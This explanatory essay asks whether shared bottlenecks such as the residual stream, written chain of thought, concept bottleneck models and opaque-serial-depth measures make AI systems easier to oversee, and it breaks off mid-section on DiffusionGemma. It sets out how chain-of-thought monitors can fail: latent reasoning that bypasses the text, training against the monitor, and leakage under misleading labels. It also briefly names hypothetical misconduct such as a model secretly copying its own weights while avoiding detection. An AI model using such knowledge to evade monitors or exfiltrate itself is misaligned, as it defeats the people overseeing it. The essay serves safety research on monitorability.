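# Do shared-bottleneck architectures make AI systems easier to oversee?

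## What a shared bottleneck is and what overseers need from it

A shared bottleneck is a channel of limited capacity through which the parts of a computing system must pass information to one another or to the output. Several artificial intelligence (AI) designs contain one, and some of their builders chose it so that people could read and edit what passes through. People who oversee AI systems have to notice misconduct and correct it, and whether a shared bottleneck helps them is disputed.

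Overseers have difficulty with scale. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, computes with billions of numbers, almost none of which means anything to a person on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls this a "black box" problem: people see the model's final output but often cannot understand the reasoning that produced it, so deception or the pursuit of unintended goals is hard to detect. If all the information that matters had to go through one small, readable place, an overseer could watch that place and largely ignore the rest.

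### Layers, tokens and written reasoning

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that are set in training and then stay fixed, and outputs a new list. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, so an overseer would look at them to learn what the network is doing at a given moment.

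A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, runs these lists through its layers, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Nearly all leading models do this with an architecture known as the transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as built around a residual stream: a list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After *n* layers the stream at one position holds

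hₙ = h₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

where h₀ is the token's starting list and each f is what one layer added. The stream does no processing itself. It is the channel through which all the layers communicate, and in large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, that is, tens of thousands of numbers for each token. Components known as attention heads copy information from the stream at one position to the stream at another.

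A transformer produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, called the chain of thought, before answering. This working is ordinary text, so a person can read it. It also serves as a memory for intermediate results, because it re-enters the network at the first layer. A model can do some reasoning in its activations without writing anything down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

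### Where the word "workspace" comes from

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of human consciousness. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes the theory's picture of the mind as many fairly independent modules, for vision, motor control and so on, all connected to a single workspace. The modules work in parallel and can together handle practically unlimited amounts of information. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so information from the modules competes to enter it. Whatever gets in is then sent to all the modules at once, which Baars calls broadcast. The theory explains binocular rivalry well, an effect in which a viewer shown a different picture in each eye sees one and then the other, never both together. According to the theory, information is conscious when it is in the workspace, but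 an engineer can use the architecture without accepting that claim. *Mind the gap*, an article on creativity, likens the workspace to the "blackboard" of early AI programs and gives the strictest reading of Baars, on which the modules exchange information only through the workspace.

### Narrow, shared, legible, mandatory

Arguments about bottlenecks often conflate four properties, but a channel can easily have some of them without the others. A channel is narrow if it carries little information compared with the computation around it, and shared if many parts of the system can write to it and read from it. It is legible if a person or a trusted program can interpret its contents. It is mandatory if nothing can affect the output without passing through it.

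A channel can be narrow, shared, legible or mandatory without having any of the other three properties. A single attention head is narrow, since it typically works with only 64 or 128 numbers. But no other head writes to its channel, information can go through the heads beside it instead, and the numbers are meaningless to people. Suppose several networks post lists of numbers to a common store of unlimited size and can also signal one another directly. That store is shared, but it isn't narrow, legible or mandatory. A program's log in plain English is legible, but it can grow without limit, no other part of the program reads it, and deleting it doesn't change what the program does. In a plain layered network with no shortcuts, every middle layer is mandatory because information must pass through it. But the layer can be any width, it takes input from one neighbour and passes output to one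 other, and nobody can read its activations.

Narrowness is also relative to how many components use the channel. The residual stream can carry tens of thousands of numbers per token, but Elhage and colleagues point out that one layer of a transformer usually has four times as many neurons (its basic computing units) as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and just as many neurons in later layers will read from it. By that comparison the residual stream is narrow, shared and mandatory, but it is still not legible.

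Some designers want only the first two properties. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) describes a network of specialist modules that compete to write to a workspace of limited capacity, which all of them then read. On a range of visual reasoning tests, this design did better than the usual one, in which modules exchange information in pairs. That improvement was reason enough to use the workspace, whether or not people could read it.

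Legibility can depend on how much work the reader puts in. DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds. It passes the draft, which anyone can read, from each round to the next, along with a list of numbers for every position in the draft, which looks unreadable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) cut these lists down to the few tokens that the model rated at least 3 percent probable. Scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science held up, and the remaining tokens were mostly guesses at words in the final text, at the same position or close by. The researchers warn that their result depends on particular choices in this model's design and training, and that future models could be much more opaque.

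A channel can also be more or less mandatory. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can carry out without passing through an interpretable step. Only longer computations have to pass through such a step, so shorter ones can stay hidden. The measure is only as reliable as the judgment about which steps are interpretable. For DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues put the opaque serial depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the lists of numbers count as unreadable, and at 1.1 times if they count as readable.

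### Monitoring and intervention

Overseers want two things from a bottleneck. One is monitoring, which means reading the channel to learn what the system is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which an automated monitor reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify properties of a system's behaviour, such as misconduct, from what they can read.

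Monitoring does not require a complete record, since a written plan to cheat is incriminating whatever else the model left out. But Korbak and colleagues stress that innocent-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when a task does not force the model to reason in writing, because the objectionable reasoning may have taken place in the activations.

Overseers also want to intervene, which means changing the channel's contents by hand to change what the system does. This requires more than accuracy, because editing even an accurate log does nothing if no later step depends on it. The contents must be faithful, in that they mean what they appear to mean and cause what the system does next.

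Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, treat these as separate requirements. Under the heading of causal faithfulness they ask that an overseer be able to predict the effect of an edit before making it. If Δ is the change in the output score that actually follows an edit, and Δ̂ is the change predicted beforehand, then the channel passes when

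|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some small tolerance ξ. Semantic faithfulness concerns the human side, chiefly whether the label on each item accurately describes what the item encodes. A channel can satisfy the inequality exactly and still carry misleading labels, in which case the overseer has a lever that works reliably and a wrong idea of what it is attached to.

### Four ways a bottleneck can fail

The most direct failure is bypass, where information affects the output without passing through the bottleneck. Sometimes designers build it in. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid models that compute their output from both a set of named concepts and a side channel whose contents have no names, because the named concepts alone leave out information the task requires. Bypass can also arise unintentionally. *A global workspace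 in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in Anthropic's model Claude. Claude then named the language of a Spanish passage as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Leakage is harder to spot because the information does pass through the bottleneck, but under the wrong label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes something about gender. An auditor looking for gender bias would find no concept labelled "gender" in use. Turning "sports" down would have the numerical effect the auditor predicted, so the usual check on an intervention would not reveal the leakage either.

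A channel may also start out legible and become illegible during training. Developers commonly reward a reasoning model for correct final answers, and that reward does not favour reasoning in plain English. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes further risks. Developers may train a model against the monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally include the reasoning in the material they grade. Even when they grade only the answer, the same network writes both answer and reasoning, so pressure on one can shape the other. The loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model explicitly for monitorability improved it, including in models where it had already degraded, although it is not yet clear how well the gains survive further training. The same paper distinguishes failures of the text from failures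 of the monitor. A monitor can misjudge a perfectly clear passage, and redesigning the channel will not fix that.

Finally, overseers need a bottleneck that developers will adopt. One that makes a model weaker, slower or more expensive to train may work as designed and still protect no one, because developers will build something else. Gao and colleagues describe an "alignment tax" on models whose internal variables have to match human concepts. Madsen and colleagues reply that in their experiments the penalty was small and did not grow as they scaled the models up. These drawbacks also matter for the other failures, because designers can often reduce them by weakening the bottleneck. Hybrid models, for example, have side channels to recover lost accuracy.

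### The designs and the positions

Most of the evidence comes from five examples. In a blackboard system, a type of AI program much older than language models, separate expert programs solve a problem together by posting partial solutions to a common store. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from its input, then computes its output from those predictions. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs, has a layer of named concepts just before its output and an unnamed channel for information those concepts don't cover. Reasoning models write out their working in text before they answer. Claude contains a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word. Anthropic's researchers regard these patterns, which no one designed, as a kind of workspace.

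Researchers hold four competing positions on such designs. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, hold that developers should train models around named concepts from the start, because post-hoc interpretability, the attempt to explain a network after training, cannot guarantee that its explanations match the computation. Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect written reasoning. They argue that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through it and that people can, for now, mostly understand it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports Anthropic's findings on Claude, argues that a network can form a workspace that researchers did not build in, and that they can read it. Sceptics hold that narrowing a channel does not in itself make it readable and may well make it harder to read, as Elhage and colleagues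 expected of the residual stream, where many neurons have to share few dimensions.

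## The case for building named concepts into the model

Madsen and colleagues argue that people can rely on an explanation of a neural network only if its developers trained the network to compute through the things the explanation mentions. They concede that a tool applied after training may give a correct answer in a particular case. But they object that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so there is no reason to expect the activations to divide into meaningful parts for a tool to find.

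The argument is older than today's language models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) examined the practice of explaining a model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so in practice it must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even when the outputs match, the two models may reach them in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race affected that model's output, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objected that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race correlates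 with age and criminal history, and the journalists' model was linear while COMPAS apparently is not.

### What post-hoc tools measure

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a finished network's activations to detect some property, such as the tense of a sentence. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the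 networks started with. When they started with random ones instead, accuracy for tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent. A probe for deception might likewise detect information that the network does not use.

Feature attributions score each part of an input by its importance to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map called a saliency map. Many methods rely on gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in a feature, but people usually want to know what would happen if the feature were missing. Suppose a network's output rises with the amount of red in a picture and then levels off. For a very red picture the gradient is zero, though removing the red would change the output a great deal. Other methods remove the feature, typically by replacing it with zeros or random tokens. But the network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output may be a poor guide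 to the feature's normal role.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), whose lead author Julius Adebayo later co-founded Guide Labs, tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly labelled images. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed, and the rest produced very similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), Adebayo likens post-hoc interpretation to "reading tea leaves" and shows that 15 methods still give plausible maps for a network with a randomised last layer.

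Sparse autoencoders are a newer tool. They are small networks that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations as a weighted sum of directions, with most of the weights at zero. Researchers name each direction by looking at the text that activates it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders could recover 3,200 known directions from artificial activations built out of them. In the more realistic of two set-ups, where some directions occurred far more often than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the fourth found 43 percent. The paper also compared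 autoencoders fully trained on real language models with versions that had some parts fixed at, or kept close to, random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

These results discredit the usual scores more than they discredit autoencoders. When all directions were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. One of the restricted versions also let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which left some room for learning.

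*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. This can happen because there are too few observations to tell them apart, or because the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. Madsen and colleagues add that two equally accurate networks can work differently inside, so even a correct explanation may hold only for the network from one training run. If developers fix the list of concepts in advance, every run at least uses the same concept names.

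But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a different conclusion from much the same evidence. It recommends keeping post-hoc methods, reporting their uncertainty, and checking each finding against the same method's result on a randomised network. Gao and colleagues also say that methods that alter a network's internal parts and measure the effect are more faithful than the rest, at least locally. So the evidence shows that post-hoc explanations need independent checks and that many popular ones fail them, but it doesn't rule out that some could pass.

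### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues list five conditions and match each to something developers can do in training. Two of these conditions are the requirements already described. Agreement means that edits have predictable effects, and interpretation means that labels are accurate.

| Condition | What it requires | How developers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The items in the explanation take part in computing the output | Put the concepts on the path to the output |
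| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit | Compute the output from the concepts by simple arithmetic |
| Validity | Edits produce states of a kind the network met in training | Train on inputs with parts masked out; keep concept edits within their usual range |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes its item | Label the training data with concepts and penalise wrong concept predictions |
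| Coverage | The items account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Penalise reliance on anything outside the concepts |

Probes fall short on agreement, and attribution methods that fill gaps with zeros fall short on validity. Coverage matters because a network could have a good concept layer but do most of its computation elsewhere. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that meets all five conditions is only partly transparent. An overseer can see which concepts produced an output, but not how the earlier layers computed them.

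### How a concept bottleneck model works

The model for this approach is a type of image classifier. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea that other researchers had used in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, before ordinary neural networks overtook it in accuracy. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an input *x* and predicts the values of *k* named concepts. The second, *f*, takes those values and predicts the label:

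ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

Since *f* receives only the predicted concepts ĉ, the model has to use them to make its prediction, and people can read them. To convert an ordinary network, developers resize one layer to *k* units, one per concept, and train each unit to match its concept.

Suppose a bird classifier has three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1: *a* for a white belly, *b* for a cone-shaped beak and *c* for grey wings. Its score for "gull" is

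s = 2a − 3b + c − 1

and it converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For one photograph, *g* predicts a = 0.9, b = 0.6 and c = 0.7. The score is 1.8 − 1.8 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43. The classifier leans slightly against "gull", and the reason is plain: the supposed cone-shaped beak has cancelled out the white belly. A person looks at the photograph, sees that the beak is not cone-shaped, and sets *b* to 0. The score becomes 1.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability 0.82.

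The person could have calculated the change in the score exactly beforehand, because removing 0.6 of a concept with weight −3 adds 1.8. The correction changes the model's estimate of the beak, not the bird itself, so a concept can be useful without causing the label. Koh and colleagues give the example that swelling could help a model predict arthritis even if it were only a symptom.

Each training example needs both the correct label *y* and the true concept values *c*. Training uses two losses, which are measures of error to be reduced. The label loss L_Y compares the predicted label with the true one, and the concept loss L_C compares each predicted concept value with its true value. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

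In independent training, *g* learns to predict concepts from inputs while *f* separately learns to predict labels from the true concept values. Developers connect the two only afterwards. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the values that *g* predicts, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn at once by reducing a weighted sum:

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

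The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and as λ grows, the method approaches sequential training.

The choice of training method affects what the model learns from the gull photograph. An independent *f* would learn from the true concept values, 1, 0 and 1. It would not be trained on uncertain values like b = 0.6, but would respond well to a correction. A sequential *f* would learn from the predicted values, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. If *g* often mistook gulls' beaks for cones, *f* could learn to give *b* less weight, which would improve its unaided guesses but make a correction to *b* less effective. In joint training, the label loss also affects *g* and can pull a concept's value away from the truth when that improves the label prediction, which is one way leakage occurs. A larger λ makes the concept loss counteract this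 pull more strongly. With a standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the label loss on this photograph is 0.85 and the three concept losses add up to 1.38. The concept losses make up most of the total at λ = 1, but less than 2 percent at λ = 0.01.

### The 2020 experiments

Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, which the models had to grade for arthritis on a four-level scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The X-ray figures below are root mean square errors on the four-level scale.

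| Model | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models competitive. That is fair for the X-rays, where a sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The restriction seems to have caused the loss, since the network in the last row learned the same concepts without routing its predictions through them, and its accuracy improved. But that network doesn't use its concept predictions to produce the final prediction, so correcting them has no effect.

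The X-ray task was also a favourable one. Radiologists use these very concepts to assign the grade, so little else in the image should matter. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which all the relationships are linear and found that, with enough data, the bottleneck model's excess error divided by the ordinary model's is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where *d* is the number of input dimensions and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the labels and the concepts. If there is one concept for every hundred input dimensions and the concepts are almost free of noise, the ratio can fall to about 0.01. If concepts and labels are equally noisy, the bound is only about 0.5. The benefit therefore depends on having a short list of concepts that people can measure reliably.

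The researchers also tested the post-hoc alternative by training linear probes to find the same concepts in the ordinary network. On the X-ray concepts, the probes' average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On the bird concepts, it was 9 percent, compared with 3 percent. The gap is unsurprising, since only the bottleneck models had learned from concept labels throughout training, but it supports the advice that developers who know which concepts they will want should train for them.

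To test corrections, the researchers simulated an expert who replaced the model's predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after the expert corrected several groups of concepts. When the expert corrected every X-ray concept, the independent model did best, although it had done slightly worse than the others without corrections. Koh and colleagues note that the bird results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never made mistakes and the "true" values described the typical member of a species rather than the individual bird.

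In a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, correcting the predicted concepts to their true values slightly increased the error. When the researchers simplified *f* to a single linear layer, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. An overseer therefore has to test the edits as well, because accurate concept predictions don't guarantee that editing them will work.

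In a final experiment, Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2 and 49.6 percent. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds and was harder to confuse with any one of them. The researchers do not expect every list of concepts to protect against changes in background this way.

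### What the position predicts

If Madsen and colleagues are right, editing a concept should change a model's behaviour in the way the concept's label suggests. Evidence of routine leakage, where concepts carry information their labels don't describe, would count against their view.

The model should also rely mainly on the named concepts, even in tasks that no short list of concepts can cover. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel that bypasses the named concepts would keep people from editing a concept cleanly, because the channel might carry the same concept. If large models need such a channel for most of what they do, the design will bring back the opacity it was meant to remove. The loss in capability should also stay small as models grow.

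The boldest prediction is that readings of a network's internals will keep failing the tests that built-in concepts pass, unless the network is trained to make them readable. The readings should vary from one training run to the next, and edits based on them should have unexpected effects. Developers would have much less reason to build in a readable channel if researchers found one in an ordinary network, correctly predicted what edits to it would do, and were right again in other networks.

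## The case for keeping written reasoning as the only long path

Korbak and colleagues argue that today's language models already have a readable bottleneck, although nobody designed it for that purpose. A transformer that reasons for long enough has to write some of its reasoning down, and it writes in the language it learned from people. On this view, developers need to avoid changes that would let long reasoning bypass the text, but they don't need to rebuild models around named concepts. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are among the companies that could make such changes, helped write the paper.

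### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In a transformer with 60 layers, the layers run in order at each token position. Attention lets a layer read from earlier positions, but only what the layers below it produced there. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never back down. If layer 10 has to build on an intermediate result from layer 50, the model has to finish its pass, choose a token that expresses the result, and take that token in at layer 1 on the next pass. One pass allows at most 60 layers of work in a row, so any longer chain of dependent steps has to go through tokens.

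Layer 51 at a later position can read layer 50's result from an earlier position directly, so a model can carry forward a great deal of information that doesn't appear in its text. It can also do a great deal of work in parallel without writing it out, such as recalling a hundred separate facts. The limit applies to serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as planning moves that each depend on the likely reply to the last.

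Korbak and colleagues claim that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. They call this the externalised reasoning property. The architecture guarantees only the first part. Whether people can understand the text depends on training. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict human text, it learns to use words much as people do, but the architecture would not stop it from giving its tokens private meanings.

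Written reasoning is also useful for oversight because of how developers usually train reasoning models. They reward the final answer and mostly don't grade the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal an intention to misbehave that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. When a user prompts an ordinary model to explain its steps, the explanation is part of the answer, and the model has learned to make answers look helpful and harmless.

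Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so. A model may write out its thoughts on an easy task because it usually does, and a monitor can catch misconduct that way. But the model could lose this habit if it learned that someone was reading, or if developers penalised long reasoning. The need is harder to lose, but it protects only against harms that require long reasoning. The researchers think many of the worst harms do, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, because they involve planning and avoiding detection. They leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general.

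An alignment researcher had made a similar proposal when chain of thought was still only a prompting technique. The plan was to force a language model to think out loud, test whether the written reasoning produced the answer, and block the model's actions if the reasoning was objectionable. One suggestion was to give the model fewer layers so that it would depend more on its text. A critic objected that an AI could do enormous damage as a side effect of a large project without ever reasoning about people, so its text would contain nothing to flag. The researcher replied that the plan targeted reasoning people would disapprove of, such as plans to deceive or gain power, and would not address other dangers. The position of Korbak and colleagues has the same limit.

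### Measuring the longest unread stretch

The argument depends on how much a model can do between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of this in March 2026. Later that year, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gave it a more specific definition. The table illustrates the idea by counting layers in three versions of a 60-layer model that produces 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

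| Design | Longest unread stretch |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 layers |
| All layers run twice before each token | 120 layers |
| Activations fed back into the first layer at every token | 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 layers |

In the standard model, the count of unread steps restarts at every token, so writing more text does not lengthen the unread stretch. In the last design, the model never has to turn its intermediate results into words, so the stretch grows with every step. Recurrent layers, which pass a running summary from each token to the next, fall in between. An unread path through them can go up through 60 layers and sideways through 1,000 tokens, or about 1,060 steps. If a model can store activations in a lasting memory, process them further and write them back, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the unread path, because each stored item may already result from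 any amount of unread work.

Running a model's layers twice, known as looping, is not a special danger in itself. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an article on a recent OpenAI model, supports the view that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, and it may even be slightly easier because the reused weights restrict what the model can compute. But some looped designs keep the activations from both passes in one shared store, so the first pass at a new token can use the second pass's activations from the previous token. Each token then adds another 60 layers to the unread path, which comes to about 60,000 layers over 1,000 tokens, even though no token gets more than two passes.

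Layers are a loose unit, because designers can group the same operations into layers in different ways. Both papers therefore treat the network as a circuit of simple operations called gates, most of which combine two numbers into one. The depth of a computation *f* is

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

where *C* is any circuit of permitted size that computes *f*, and *P* is any path that does not pass through a readable point. Taking the minimum over circuits removes steps that are serial only because of how a programmer happened to write them. The limit on size is necessary because an enormous lookup table could replace almost any computation with a shallow one. Sheffield and colleagues set it at 10²⁶ gates. Nobody can find the true minimum for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds, which is the safer direction for an overseer to be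 wrong in.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two middle layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first middle layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a cut-off, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them and applies a cut-off. The addition takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the sums, so this layer takes four steps. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

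Since doubling the quantity of numbers in a sum adds only one step, making a model wider adds little depth. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of dimensions in the residual stream and *S* the number of tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. For 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and 1,000 tokens, the result is 60 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 4,740. A text of a million tokens raises it only to 5,340. Feeding activations back at each of 1,000 tokens raises it to about 4.7 million.

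A depth figure means little unless readers know how it was calculated. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic tool. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow each gate to do more, got 1,954. They advise developers who keep their architectures secret to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

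Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that shallow computation limits what a model can plan. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that a long serial computation can, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. But these results apply as problems grow without limit. We cannot infer from them how dangerous a plan a model could form within 5,000 steps, so the threshold at which hidden reasoning becomes a serious risk has to be found by experiment.

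### What counts as a readable point

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide: testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from what is at that point, or considering what training encouraged the model to put there. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, build on the training approach because developers can apply it before they train anything. They call a point natural-language-rooted if it meets four conditions.

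The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at that point. This training ties tokens to their ordinary meanings, since a model that used words differently would be bad at predicting what people write. Sheffield and colleagues interpret the condition broadly, counting code, images and audio, as well as reasoning text copied from another model, even if it is garbled.

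Developers must not expand the set of possible outputs beyond those that pretraining gave a meaning. Meta's COCONUT breaks this rule by feeding its activations back into its first layer in place of words. Activations can carry far more information than words. In Gemma 3 1B, each token comes from a vocabulary of 262,144 and can carry at most 18 bits, while the activations at one position consist of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. Abstract chain of thought also breaks the rule, because the model reasons in newly invented tokens that are as narrow as words but have no meaning that people could look up.

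One condition is that developers do not retrain the model to treat familiar tokens as a different kind of data. Without this condition, a developer could use a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into text and back, to pass a model's activations from step to step as long paragraphs. Every step's input and output would be in English. But if training rewarded text from which the tool could reconstruct the activations exactly, the words could become an arbitrary code for them, and the system would work much like COCONUT.

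No gradients may flow back through the point during training. The training program uses gradients to work out how to adjust each number to improve the result. In an ordinary reasoning model, choosing a token blocks them, and reinforcement learning can only make whole tokens more or less likely. If gradients could pass, training could adjust a token's numbers in whatever direction helped the later layers, regardless of what the word means. Sheffield and colleagues think their other conditions already rule this out, but they state this condition separately because gradient flow is an especially likely way for a channel to become unreadable.

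The depth calculation is meant to exclude what later happens to the text. Reinforcement learning, penalties for long reasoning and direct training on the reasoning do not normally change a model's depth, even if the text turns into gibberish. Training a model to do several written steps in a single pass does not normally change it either. Developers can therefore calculate depth from a design and training plan alone, before spending money on the model. A low figure limits how long a chain of reasoning can avoid the text, but it is not evidence that the text is legible or faithful.

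Depth also doesn't measure how much a model achieves within each pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, also reason better without writing anything down. For that reason, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants leading developers to publish perplexity alongside the length of task their models can do without written reasoning. So models could become harder to monitor while their depth stayed the same. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

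### Depth in open-weight models

Researchers can calculate a good upper bound on a model's depth when its developers publish the design. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and depth closely followed the number of layers. Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models wider and let them write for longer. Across these models, depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token, so a model with sixteen times as many active weights is only about twice as deep.

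Sheffield and colleagues use this to estimate future growth. Under a common rule for efficient training, active weights grow with the square root of training compute, so depth would grow with the eighth root of compute. If training compute keeps increasing fivefold a year, depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. A developer could double depth at once by looping a whole model twice.

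DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 stood out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high figure because each of its 61 layers runs a 100-step rescaling procedure twice, which adds 12,200 steps. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could not do any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3 gets extra depth from a form of attention that carries a running state from token to token. They consider this depth somewhat worrying, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers. These errors are small compared with the thousandfold increases the measure is mainly meant to catch.

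### DiffusionGemma, a disputed case

DiffusionGemma is hard to classify because it passes both tokens and activations between its rounds of revision. It starts with a draft of 256 random tokens. In each round, it runs the whole draft through a transformer in which every position can read every other. It keeps the tokens it is fairly sure of and replaces the rest with new random ones. For each position, it also passes on a list of numbers

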